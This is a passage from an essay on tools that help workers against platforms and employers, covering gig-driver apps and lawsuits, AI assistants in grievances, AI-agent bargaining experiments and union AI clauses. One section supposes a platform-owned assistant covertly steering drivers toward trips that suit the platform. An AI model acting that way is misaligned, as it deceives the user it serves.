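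The security argument is reasonable for an app that asks for a driver's password, because anyone who steals the password could see personal details or lock the driver out of the account. GigU replied that it never logs in to a driver's account and works entirely on the phone, using what is already on the screen. It compared itself to a fellow driver looking over and giving advice. But a program with permission to read the screen may also be able to see private messages and bank details, so drivers still have to trust the company that makes it.

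Lyft could address most of its security concern by offering approved access that doesn't require a password. Its rule also affects apps that don't refuse trips. The Rideshare Guy lists Gridwise, which records drivers' earnings, among the affected services, although recording earnings doesn't make passengers wait.

Cancellations are a more serious complaint than refusals. A passenger whose driver cancels has already been told a car is coming and has to start again. When a driver refuses an offer quickly, the platform can try the next driver at once, and the passenger may never notice.

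GigU also told drivers that it was "100% invisible to the platforms" and that nobody had lost an account for using it. Drivers can't check either claim, and they bear the risk if GigU is wrong. A driver who lost an account for using it would lose an income, and GigU would lose only that driver's subscription.

### Uber's case in Brazil

Uber sued in Brazil to make StopClub permanently stop offering some of its features, particularly one that calculates a trip's earnings and one that automatically refuses offers. Uber argued that StopClub led drivers to break their contracts by letting another company capture information from the Uber app. StopClub said it used only what drivers could already see and did not interfere with Uber's systems. Mercado&Consumo's *Cade vai apurar práticas da Uber que restringem ferramentas que calculam ganhos* sets out both sides' arguments.

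Uber lost the lawsuit. GigU says that it won by three votes to one in the appeals court, and that press coverage of the case tripled its revenue. It does not give the revenue figures, so the increase may have been small. Still, drivers who had never heard of StopClub learned from the coverage that Uber wanted to stop them using it.

In its public defence, Uber concentrated on automatic refusals. It cited a driver in Aracaju who used a bot to turn down more than 1,100 trips in a day. Uber said that more than a thousand passengers may have waited longer as a result, and that other drivers missed out on those offers.

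The example is less damaging than it sounds, because by Uber's account such bots refuse a trip within hundredths of a second. At five hundredths of a second each, 1,100 refusals take less than a minute. A driver who ignored the same offers until a 15-second limit ran out would hold them up for more than four and a half hours. Each refusal should also give another driver an offer, unless the passenger gives up first, though it may be an offer that nobody wants. Uber has a better argument if its system kept counting the Aracaju driver as available, because passengers nearby might then have expected a quick pick-up from somebody who was refusing almost everything.

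None of this applies to the earnings calculator. Uber says its drivers are independent professionals who are free to decline offers, and a driver who declines one after reading that it works out at $18 an hour is doing exactly that. Uber's objection to the calculator is about who may read the screen, which has much less to do with how long passengers wait.

StopClub also complained to Brazil's competition authority, CADE, that Uber was abusing its dominant position. StopClub said Uber had told drivers to uninstall the app and avoid others like it. Uber called the matter a private dispute with no effect on competition, and said there was no concrete sign that StopClub would fail without the two features. CADE's investigators did not think this settled the matter and opened an inquiry in January 2025. The next month, CADE ordered Uber to supply its revenue in Brazil, its number of active drivers,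 and the number of drivers it had banned since 2020, with the reasons, according to WageIndicator's *Uber Ordered to Provide Data on Operations and Driver Bans Since 2020* (2025). If CADE published those records, they could help test GigU's claim that none of its users had been banned.

The investigators later closed the case. A member of CADE's Tribunal, its decision-making board, then asked the Tribunal to review it (Baumert, 2026, *Brazil CADE request to review Uber, StopClub published in Official Journal*). The Tribunal unanimously agreed in July 2026 and also took up a similar complaint from the company Wexp (MLex, 2026, *Brazil CADE Tribunal to examine two complaints against Uber*). The Tribunal can leave the cases closed or send them for a deeper investigation.

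A CADE ruling in StopClub's favor could matter more than its court victory. The court refused to make StopClub withdraw its features, but that alone does not require Uber to keep its app compatible with them. MLex describes the complaints as partly about access to data and to the technical connections between services. An app maker needs that access to be confident that a platform's next update won't break its features.

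### Investing in an app that a platform can block

The threat of a block can discourage investment even if the platform never carries it out. Suppose an app costs $2 million to develop and then makes $500,000 a year. If there is a 10% chance at the end of each year that a platform will block it permanently, it will last ten years on average and make $5 million. If the chance is 50%, it will last two years on average and make $1 million, half of what it cost. The app is worth funding only in the first case, even if drivers value it equally in both.

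The actual record is less bleak than the second case. Mystro survived Lyft's blocks, and GigU came out of Uber's lawsuit with more customers and then expanded abroad. But these are the companies that lasted long enough for people to write about them. An investor who read about Mystro's trouble in 2019 and decided not to fund a similar app would not appear in the record.

Platforms have also influenced which tools developers can sell. Reading the screen appeals to developers because it needs no password or permission, but the app gets only the information the platform chooses to display. An app can tell a British Uber driver within seconds whether a trip pays £20 an hour, but it can't work out Uber's cut because the screen doesn't show the passenger's fare. If Uber also removed the distance or destination from its offers, the app could no longer calculate the hourly pay.

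## Can general-purpose AI assistants fill the gap?

A worker who thinks her overtime pay is wrong may not need an app made for the purpose. She can photograph her contract and payslips, then ask a general AI assistant such as ChatGPT to check the sums and draft a formal grievance to her employer. She can also ask what similar jobs pay, and rehearse asking for a raise while the assistant plays a difficult manager. The assistant is either free or available for a small monthly subscription. Since it can do all these tasks, the lack of specialised tools for workers might not matter much.

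General-purpose assistants are the strongest argument against the idea that markets supply too few tools for workers. The companies that make them don't need to find 40,000 drivers willing to pay, because they spread the cost over everyone who uses the assistant, including people who want help with homework or recipes. Free-riding is hardly a problem when the tool writes a letter about one person's overtime. No employer could get ChatGPT removed from an app store by complaining about a trademark.

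Workers in Britain and Ireland seem to be using AI assistants in disputes, and unions can build software more cheaply than before. But an assistant can't access records that the employer doesn't share. In experiments where both sides had an AI agent, the side with the weaker model often got a worse deal.

### Grievances and tribunal claims

Most of the evidence that workers use assistants this way comes from surveys of employers and HR staff, who receive the complaints. More than half of British HR professionals have noticed more employees using AI to write grievances, complaints and appeals, according to The Global Recruiter's *Experts warn employers over growing use of AI in workplace grievances* (2026). Nearly three-quarters of European business leaders report an increase in AI-assisted complaints, grievances or legal claims, according to Colletta's *AI-assisted employee complaints are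 on the rise* (2026). A third survey, by the insurance broker Gallagher, is weaker evidence than the headline of Actuarial Post's report on it suggests, *1 in 3 employers link AI to rising workplace disputes*, because the 33% is a share only of employers who had already seen a rise in bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes.

These surveys count employers who have noticed workers using AI, and an employer can't always tell whether a person or an AI wrote a letter. They don't show how many workers with a dispute use an assistant, or whether those who do get a better result.

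Tribunal claims against British employers rose by 39% in a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Applications for interim relief, which can make an employer reinstate a dismissed worker or keep paying her while the case goes on, increased more than a hundredfold. There used to be about 20 a year, but the presidents of the employment tribunals now say that "most offices are receiving a similar number each month". Nine offices at that rate would account for a hundredfold rise.

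The judges think AI is "likely behind" the growth in these applications and in the complexity of claims. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) describes their evidence as anecdotal, and a 39% rise in claims could have other causes, such as more dismissals. The rise in interim relief applications is harder to explain without AI, because a sudden rush for one little-known procedure looks as if thousands of people got the same suggestion. Something similar may be happening in Ireland, where an employment law expert says in The Irish Times' *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims* (2026) that tools like ChatGPT make the official complaints process more accessible and could be contributing to a rise in cases.

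The quality of the assistants' advice is less clear. Tim Lang, a solicitor quoted by The Global Recruiter, says AI-drafted grievances are often too long and cite irrelevant or outdated law. Jessica Bass, a partner at another law firm, describes a "kitchen sink" approach, in which workers include every possible claim, however weak, sometimes over hundreds of pages. But Lang hears about these documents from employers who want legal advice, so he is unlikely to see a short, accurate letter that persuaded a manager to correct a payslip.

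A fair test would give an assistant and a trained adviser the same real employment questions and have lawyers mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. It would also have to compare the assistant with whatever help workers would otherwise have. Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer, points out that many workers can't afford a lawyer and that legal aid is limited. For those workers, advice that is right most of the time may be much better than none, unless it leads them to turn down a reasonable settlement.

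The tribunals' backlog of individual claims grew by 55% in the year to March 2026, from about 41,000 to 64,000, and reached about 70,000 by the end of June. Parsons says some claims may not be heard until 2030 or later. Because there are only so many judges, each extra claim makes other workers wait longer, including those with stronger cases. An assistant can therefore help its user while doing less for workers as a group, much as a driver's app can win its user the best trips at other drivers' expense.

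In Britain, even a weak claim gives a worker some leverage, because filing is free and the loser rarely has to pay the other side's costs. An employer may settle rather than pay a lawyer to read 300 pages written by the worker's AI assistant. Some of those settlements will go to workers whom the employer treated badly, but others will go to workers with weak claims because their filings were so long.

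### Cheaper software for small unions

Falling prices also affect what a union can build. The research group Epoch AI measures the price of AI as the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that this price falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the drop is closer to fivefold a year.

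*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year, which would still cut a $100 cost to $20 or less in a year. The bigger uncertainty is whether either figure applies to workers' problems. The five benchmarks in Epoch AI's full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), cover maths, science and games of skill. A model can score well on all of them and still get a payslip wrong or fail to give the correct deadline for a driver's appeal in Colorado.

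AI is nonetheless good at removing some of the obstacles that held back earlier worker tools. Worker groups needed researchers to run the Shipt Calculator, but a coding assistant can now write that sort of program from a description in plain English. It could also write software to match Uber's unnumbered trip and payment files, or copy a driver's earnings from photographs into a spreadsheet, which the union's legal team in Washington State used to do by hand. Someone at the union still has to check the result, because a wrong figure for lost wages could damage a good claim.

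But programming is only part of a tool's cost. The hypothetical tool for drivers costs $2 million a year and earns $40,000. Suppose $1.2 million of that cost is software, and the other $800,000 goes to recruiting drivers, checking their data and answering the platform's lawyers.

| Invented example | Before | Software 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $1,200,000 | $92,000 |
| Recruiting, checking and legal costs | $800,000 | $800,000 |
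| Total cost | $2,000,000 | $892,000 |
| Revenue | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The tool now costs less than half as much, but that is still 22 times what it earns. A union with 10,000 members is better placed because it can announce the tool in its newsletter, pay for it from dues and ask existing staff to check the results. Cheap software therefore helps most where workers already have an organisation, and does much less for a lone developer trying to reach workers without one.

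### When both sides have an agent

An employee can use AI to write a grievance, and the employer can use AI to answer it. Each side could also have an AI agent bargain for it, making and accepting offers on its behalf. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of bargaining with buyers and sellers of goods.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over real products, including electronics, cars and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its own budget. Each of nine models, ranging from the old GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with up to 30 rounds to reach a deal.

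To measure how much a weaker model loses in bargaining, the researchers first had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargain with itself. The average price was about $1,423,000, evidently because homes dominated the total. GPT-3.5 paid about $30,000 (2%) more when it replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the buyer, and received about $201,000 (14%) less when it was the seller. The three weak models lost 9.5% on average as sellers.

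Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but their percentages are falls in the sale price, so the fall in profit would be greater. A dealer who pays $80 for something and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 14% of the price and 70% of the profit. This matters for workers because they sell their time, and a driver has to cover fuel and insurance before earning anything.

Some of the weaker buyer agents also told the seller their budget despite instructions not to, and then accepted prices above the retail price. In a pay negotiation, the equivalent would be an agent that reveals the lowest wage its user would take. Agents with generous budgets also bargained less hard, even though their instructions were to get the lowest price they could.

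Most of those models are now obsolete, and nobody in the experiment owned the goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used more recent models and real belongings. In it, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell things for them, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, with no human approving the deals. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best.

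For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Those are large differences when the average price was about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet people gave both models' deals almost the same fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

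Anthropic sells both models and charges more for the better one, so the result suits it commercially. Its volunteers were also colleagues with little at stake. Still, the finding that people didn't notice is worrying for workers. Someone whose agent accepts $24 an hour has no way to tell that a better one would have got $26.

A larger study suggests that the better model doesn't always win. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. Among models from the same company, more capable ones took a larger share of the gains. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was selling, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Between companies, capability predicted the split poorly. Alibaba's best model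 kept only 27% when it sold to the other companies' best models.

The agents' patience affected the split far more than which model they used. The researchers told each agent how much value it would lose with every round of delay, and these settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. A worker could in principle tell her agent to bargain as if she could afford to wait. But the agents in the experiment knew each other's settings, and an employer can often guess when a worker needs money soon.

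Clever instructions may still help. Liang and Xu describe an international competition with more than 180,000 negotiations, in which the strategy people wrote into their prompts was a central influence on the results. At Anthropic, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference once the analysis accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. A tough manner may matter less than a well-planned strategy, which takes some skill to devise.

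None of these experiments included the models released in autumn 2026, so they can't show whether the gap persists among today's best models. The worst errors will probably disappear. In Liang and Xu's study, the cheapest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the best models never did. A gap in bargaining skill could last longer because it also depends on the other side's agent. Even if next year's cheap models match this year's best, employers can buy better ones by then.

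An employer's better assistant matters in bargaining, but it doesn't make a worker's assistant any less useful for spotting an illegal clause in a contract. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, expect that a "good-enough" tier of agents may serve most everyday purposes even while the most advanced systems keep an advantage. For workers, that tier probably covers checking payslips and contracts and writing first drafts of grievances. It may not cover negotiating pay with an employer that has spent more on its agent.

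### Whose side is the assistant on?

A capable AI agent is of little use to a worker if it serves someone else. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish two kinds of agent. A platform agent belongs to a company that stands between the user and other people, and serves that company's interests. An agent advocate represents only its user, as a lawyer should represent a client, and might run on the user's own device or a private, encrypted server. They expect platform agents to win by default because the big platforms already have the users and the data, and need to earn back the billions they have invested in AI.

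They are writing about the internet in general, but the difference is easy to see at work. Suppose a ride-hailing platform gave drivers a free assistant that recommended trips. The assistant would have the passengers' fares and every driver's history, so its advice could be better than any outside app's. It could also steer drivers towards the trips the platform found hardest to fill, and they would have no way to tell. The risk is simpler for an office worker who drafts a grievance with the assistant on her work account, because her employer may be able to read the draft before she sends it.

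An assistant that a worker pays for herself is safer, since its maker has a reason to keep her as a customer. But the maker also sells to employers, decides what the assistant may do and can change it overnight. If a countervailing tool is one that workers or their unions control, ChatGPT on a worker's phone doesn't qualify, however helpful its answers are. A model would qualify if a union ran it on its own computers and decided who could see members' questions.

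Kapoor and colleagues set three conditions for agent advocates to succeed. The first is public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, because a company that provides access to its model can withdraw it. The second is common technical and safety standards, including credentials that show who is responsible for an agent, and clearing houses that guard against fraud and collusion between agents. Third, competition regulators would have to stop platforms from blocking the agents.

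Proponents of agent advocates take several objections seriously. People may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system will be loyal to its user. The hardest objection is that a company selling agent advocates has to make money, and may end up building platform agents for the same reasons as everyone else. Proponents reply that capable agents make it easier to leave a platform, which is true but doesn't change the company's incentives. User ownership might change them, and workers, unlike ordinary shoppers, have unions that could own such a company.

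The condition about access has become more urgent as agents have improved. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that law and platforms' terms of service now limit agents more than technology does. An American court's preliminary ruling in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. If courts settle on that rule, a driver would need Uber's permission before her assistant could log in to her Uber account and go through her trip history.

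Pattison and colleagues propose the opposite presumption, that anyone entitled to use a service could send an agent in their place. The agent would have to identify itself, and the platform could restrict it only to prevent a specific harm, by the mildest effective means. A platform could still block an agent that refused thousands of trips a day, but it would struggle to justify blocking one that read a driver's old receipts.

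### Job applications

In hiring, for example, everyone gets the same help at once. Applicants use AI to write applications, and employers use it to sort them.

Suppose 100 people want the same ten jobs, and each has time to apply for two of them. Each employer gets about 20 applications. With an AI assistant, everyone can apply for all ten, so each employer gets 100, can't read them all and buys software to pick a shortlist. The average applicant's chance of getting a job is still one in ten. But if employers choose more or less at random, someone who still writes two applications by hand has only about a one in 50 chance. She has to use an assistant too to get back to one in ten.

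Applications may also become less informative. A carefully written letter used to show that an applicant could write and wanted that particular job. If everybody's letter is good, employers have to rely on other evidence, such as tests, interviews or personal recommendations, and recommendations favour people who already know somebody at the firm.

Some applicants do gain. A skilled electrician who writes badly, or in a second language, no longer loses out to a worse electrician with a better letter. If AI on both sides matched more people to jobs that suited them, workers and employers could both benefit. The employer would still have one advantage, because it can compare all 100 applicants, while each applicant sees only her own application and doesn't learn why the software rejected it.

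### What a cheap assistant can't supply

With AI, checking a contract, writing an appeal or programming a pay calculator takes much less money and skill than it used to. General-purpose assistants may now largely fill the gap for workers whose problem can be found in documents they already have, such as a payslip that is missing holiday pay. The tools still in short supply are those that need something no assistant can produce by itself.

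One such thing is the employer's data. Even the best model can only guess at Uber's cut of a trip if it doesn't know what the passenger paid, and a driver won't win an argument with a guess when Uber has the real number.

Assistants also do little to bring workers together. If 500 warehouse workers each ask a chatbot about the same deduction from their pay, each gets a private answer and none learns that the others asked. The company that runs the chatbot may have all 500 conversations, but it has no duty to tell the workers or their union, and it has good privacy reasons not to. Pattison and colleagues suggest that users' agents could find common grievances and help people complain or leave together. The agents would need the workers' consent and a place to pool information, which somebody would have to run.

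Finally, an assistant can't make an employer negotiate. The experiments gave both agents a reason to reach a deal, but a gig platform offers a trip at a fixed price and moves on to the next driver if the first one refuses, so the assistant has nobody to negotiate with. An assistant could write a deactivated driver a claim for lost wages as good as any made in Washington State, but the platform could ignore it in places where drivers don't have Washington's right of appeal.

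## What do unions win in AI clauses, and do they build tools of their own?

Unions can sometimes make an employer negotiate, which an AI assistant can't do. They increasingly use that power to win AI clauses, which are provisions in a collective agreement that govern how an employer may introduce or use AI. Most of these clauses entitle the union to notice of a new system and to talks about its effects. Journalists at the news company Politico used such a clause to get two AI products shut down. But only about one American worker in 25 seems to have a clause on automated management or monitoring.

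Almost all AI clauses restrict the employer's technology, and very few give workers tools of their own. Unions have built some tools themselves, but their most ambitious attempts were in Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, with help from publicly funded researchers.

### What the clauses require

Unions usually start by winning a right to notice. ZeniMax, a video-game company that Microsoft owns, must inform the union whenever AI or other automation "may impact work performed" by its members, according to Insurance Journal (2023). If the union asks, the company must negotiate over the effects. American labour law requires employers to bargain in good faith but not to agree, so the union gains time, information and perhaps some concessions, but not a veto.

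A consent clause is stronger, because the employer can't go ahead unless the worker agrees. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) describes a rule won by the performers' union SAG-AFTRA that bars studios from replacing actors with AI replicas without their consent. The union's 2023 agreement requires a "reasonably specific description" of how the studio will use the replica. But consent protects stars better than beginners, who may fear losing the part if they refuse.

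Some clauses limit monitoring and automated discipline. The national agreement between Norway's main union and employer confederations states that monitoring measures must not "go beyond the necessary scope" (translation by Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation). If a company and its local union can't agree on how to apply this, they take the dispute to the two confederations. In the United States, the Teamsters union's contract with the delivery company UPS has long barred managers from dismissing a driver on GPS data alone, except in cases of dishonesty.

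Job-security clauses promise more, but they can be hard to enforce. The digital publisher Ziff Davis agreed not to lay off any of about 60 union members, or cut their base salary, because of generative AI, according to Nieman Lab. It also cannot use AI to fill vacant positions, according to MediaPost's *Fair AI*. But employers rarely announce that AI is the reason for a layoff. If Ziff Davis cut ten jobs after a fall in advertising, the union would have to show that AI was the real cause. The same contract requires the company to mark articles as "AI-Generated Content", according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, and that is much easier to check.

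Clauses that give workers data or money are rarer. Staff on the podcast *Snap Judgment* negotiated intellectual property rights that include protection against the transfer of their work to AI models, according to the Communications Workers of America's *It's in Your Contract*. These rights give them some control over a source of income, but not a share of what AI saves or earns for the employer.

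Unions usually enforce these clauses through a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract. If the two sides can't settle it, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. This process is the main difference between an AI clause and a company's own statement of AI ethics. Microsoft had published its promise that AI systems should "treat all people fairly" before adding it to the ZeniMax agreement. The union can now file a grievance over it, although unfairness would be much harder to prove than a missed deadline for notice.

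### Training is common and limits on monitoring are not

*Negotiating Tech* (Kresge 2025), from the UC Berkeley Labor Center, is the best inventory of American contract clauses on technology. It includes provisions from over 175 of the more than 500 contracts Kresge reviewed. The inventory is a collection of useful examples, not a random sample, so that share of roughly a third doesn't measure how common such provisions are. Many of the provisions predate generative AI, but a clause that requires notice of "technological change" may still cover a chatbot.

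Kresge told Technically, a newsletter, that agreements are becoming "more specific and more directly tied" to particular systems. Provisions now often cover process, such as notice, information and a formal role in discussions. Others cover what happens once the technology arrives, including retraining, job protection and limits on surveillance.

In a sample of European agreements, employers conceded training most readily. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung researchers analysed 30 agreements on AI or algorithmic management that were in the database of WageIndicator, a foundation that collects labour data, in November 2023. Training appeared in 22 and union involvement in new technology in 18. Only three dealt with monitoring, and one with the use of AI in hiring, organising work or assessing staff. Half the agreements came from Spain, so they don't represent Europe as a whole.

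The pattern makes sense because training helps the employer get more from the software it has bought, while a limit on monitoring stops it from using something it may have paid for. But among the topics union negotiators did not yet bargain on, they most wanted to bargain on the right to challenge automated decisions.

The clauses have since become more common and more precise. In WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), Birte Dedden of the union federation UNI Europa describes a wave of new agreements in Spain and Italy. The Italian ones name particular technologies, such as AI chatbots in contact centres, and set rules for each. This avoids an argument over whether a vague clause about "innovation" applies.

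### How Politico's journalists got two AI products shut down

Politico's journalists signed their first union contract in 2024. It requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI that materially affects people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI that Politico uses in newsgathering must also meet its ethical standards and have human oversight.

Politico gave no such notice of two products. Live Summaries published AI-written coverage of the Democratic convention in August 2024 on the homepage without human editing. Capitol AI Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports. No editor checked these reports, which cited the journalists' articles. The union filed its first grievances that August, but Politico used Live Summaries again for the vice-presidential debate in October.

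An arbitrator ruled for the union in November 2025, finding that Politico had broken its duties on notice and bargaining and had published mistakes through both products, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). After months of negotiation with its journalists over a remedy, Politico agreed to close the report builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. Both accounts come from the union, though the products' closure is not in doubt.

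The case shows that an arbitrator will enforce an AI clause, but the ruling came fifteen months after the first grievances. With a delay that long, a company that wanted an AI product for a single election campaign could break its contract, use the product until polling day and lose the case a year later. A clause requiring the employer to switch off a disputed system until the arbitrator ruled would remove the incentive to do this.

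The journalists also had an argument that many workers lack, because their contract set a standard of quality. The arbitrator concluded that AI, "as used in these instances", fell short of it. A better model might meet that standard. The employer would still have to give notice, but notice alone might only have delayed the products by 60 days.

Politico's union belongs to the NewsGuild, whose president told Axios in July 2026 that it has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. An earlier CWA count found 58. Protection still varies between newsrooms with the same owner. According to Columbia Journalism Review, several unions at the newspaper group McClatchy have filed grievances over a tool that rewrites stories for particular audiences, arguing that the company broke clauses on notice of major technological changes. Whether a McClatchy article discloses the tool's use depends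 on whether the newsroom has a union and what its contract requires.

### ZeniMax and the 2026 layoffs

ZeniMax's union won its AI agreement in December 2023, when it represented 376 workers, mostly game testers. According to CODE-CWA, the CWA's campaign to organise technology and games workers, AI at the company must follow six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Members ratified the full contract 18 months later, in June 2025, and it was Microsoft's first union contract in the United States, according to Tech Edition's *ZeniMax QA workers secure first-ever U.S. union contract with Microsoft*.

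Axios summarises the agreement as requiring AI to support workers and not replace them. The 2023 wording is softer, setting a "goal" that technology should "benefit rather than harm workers". Its firm duties are to give notice and to bargain on request, and an employer could meet both and still cut jobs.

Microsoft cut jobs soon after the contract took effect. The contract let affected testers stay on for 60 days while the union negotiated, according to the games website Aftermath. The two months' pay helped anyone who would otherwise have left at once, but it didn't save the jobs.

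In July 2026 Microsoft laid off 1,600 people across its game business. The CWA complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces collective bargaining law. The union argued that Microsoft should have bargained over the layoffs before carrying them out, because the two sides were negotiating a contract. Aftermath's *Unions File Unfair Labor Complaints Against Microsoft* adds that the board has a "historic" backlog. By the end of July the union was seeking reinstatement, while the company would consider only short-term help, according to CWA District 2-13's *CWA/ZeniMax QA Effects Bargaining Update* (2026).

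*Unions Still Can't Stop Layoffs, Video Game Workers Are Finding Out* (2026), from the labour-relations consultancy LRI Online, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. That is a fair point about layoffs, but these layoffs are a poor test of the AI clause. The union's complaint does not depend on AI having caused them, and if Microsoft made the cuts for other reasons, even a perfect AI clause would not have applied.

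### What Hollywood's writers and performers won in 2026

Screenwriters and actors have more bargaining power over AI than most workers, because studios need their work and their faces. Both groups went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and signed new four-year agreements in 2026.

The Writers Guild kept the protections it had won in 2023. Studios can't make writers use software such as ChatGPT, and they can't use AI-written material to reduce writers' credit. The new agreement adds that studios must give the guild written notice if they license writers' work to train AI, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*. The guild wanted payment for that use but didn't get it. It didn't get a ban either, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). Members still approved the deal by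 4,282 votes to 456, but it also rescued their health fund and raised minimum pay, so the vote is weak evidence of what they thought of the AI terms.

SAG-AFTRA's agreement covers synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that don't copy a particular actor. A replica clause doesn't cover them, because there is no actor whose consent the studio needs. A producer who plans to use one must negotiate with the union and show that it brings "significant additional value". The two sides left that phrase undefined, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so arbitrators may have to decide whether saving money counts.

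The union can also seek damages, which need not "be limited to the compensation" a human performer would have earned, according to the agreement summary quoted in The Executive Brief's *SAG-AFTRA ratifies contract with 91.42% approval*. Suppose, as an invented example, that an actor would cost $5,000, a synthetic performer costs $1,000, and the union catches half of all violations. If damages were capped at the actor's fee, breaking the rule would cost the studio $3,500 on average, less than hiring the actor. Complying would be cheaper only if damages exceeded $8,000.

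Neither agreement gives members a general share of what studios save with AI. Even the unions with the most power over AI have mostly won a say in particular uses, and the studios turned down the writers' demand for money.

### When the employer refuses

Some employers reject even much weaker terms. At the Anchorage Daily News in Alaska, managers struck out the union's language on licensing but kept a provision that would let the company sell journalists' work for AI training. They offered no money for it, according to the union's account in NewsGuild's newsletter. The union also believed the company's draft waived the union's rights, which managers denied during bargaining. Members protested publicly because they had no AI clause to take to an arbitrator.

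At least in Europe, union agreements lack AI clauses mainly for reasons other than employer refusal. When Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung researchers asked union negotiators why their agreements contained nothing on AI, the most common answers were that talks had only just begun (17) and that other matters came first (12). Seven said the employer had refused to discuss it. These answers date from 2023 or 2024, when many workplaces had little AI to bargain about.

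Employers' best argument against the clauses is that they delay useful technology. Suppose a tool would save 200 employees half an hour a day. A 60-day notice period has about 42 working days, so the employer would lose about 4,200 hours of saved work. A rival without a union could start using the tool at once. Managers may also worry that a union will delay a harmless tool to win something unrelated, such as higher pay.

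In *Union Bargaining Tables Are Writing America's Workplace AI Rules*, Tsipursky (2026), a consultant who advises companies on AI, accepts that badly designed consultation can cause delay. But Tsipursky thinks imposing a tool has hidden drawbacks too, because staff may avoid it, work around it or have to redo its output. A company can also give notice while it is still testing the tool, which makes the delay much shorter.

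Public cases can't settle whether faulty tools or delays do more harm. Politico's products had obvious faults, and 60 days of talks with journalists might have exposed them. But unions don't file grievances when a good tool arrives two months late, so the delays that employers complain about leave little public record. Some agreements may speed adoption. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) reports that Ireland's public-service unions promised "cooperation with change", including the use of AI, in their 2024–2026 pay agreement.

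### How many workers have a clause?

Unions represented 11.2% of American workers in 2025, or about 16.5 million people. The share was 36% in education and libraries, but 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. Most ride-hailing drivers aren't in a position to win an AI clause, because the platforms treat them as self-employed and federal law gives self-employed people no right to bargain collectively. Massachusetts and California have begun to give drivers that right.

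Union contracts don't always include a clause on AI. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025 for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Of those members, 38% knew of at least one provision on automated management or electronic monitoring. Multiplying the survey's results by 11.2% gives a rough estimate for the whole workforce.

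| Provision in the contract | Union members who report it | Rough share of all US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Any on automated management or monitoring | 38% | 4.3% |
| Notice before new tools | 23% | 2.6% |
| Explanation of how the employer will use data | 18% | 2.0% |
| Right to correct data | 12% | 1.3% |

The true figure could be higher, because 42% of members didn't know whether their contract had such a provision. If all of them had one, the total would be about 9% of workers. The true figure could also be lower if members mistook a general clause for one on monitoring. Some may have, since members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a provision more often (51%) than those with contracts from 2024 or 2025 (36%), which is odd if unions have only recently taken up the subject. The survey also didn't cover clauses on generative AI, so it misses much of what journalists and actors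 have won.

Members with these provisions were more likely to feel that they understood the technology at work and had a say in it. That doesn't show the clauses caused the feeling, because a well-organised union might produce both. The clauses also seem poorly matched to need. Across nine industries, those where workers reported the most monitoring had, if anything, fewer union members with a clause.

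Coverage is patchy in Europe too, although many more workers there have a collective agreement. In Spain, 110 of the 1,773 agreements in the official statistics for 2023 regulated new technology, according to Eurofound. Those 110 agreements covered about 506,000 employees. Some experts think even fewer agreements dealt with AI.

### Do any clauses give workers tools of their own?

A union with a notice clause learns that a scheduling algorithm is coming, but it doesn't get software to test whether the algorithm gives some members worse shifts. The joint committees in many NewsGuild contracts are for discussion, and the training in European agreements mostly teaches workers to use the tools the employer has chosen. *Participatory AI* (2025) finds that the design of systems is "largely absent" from collective agreements.

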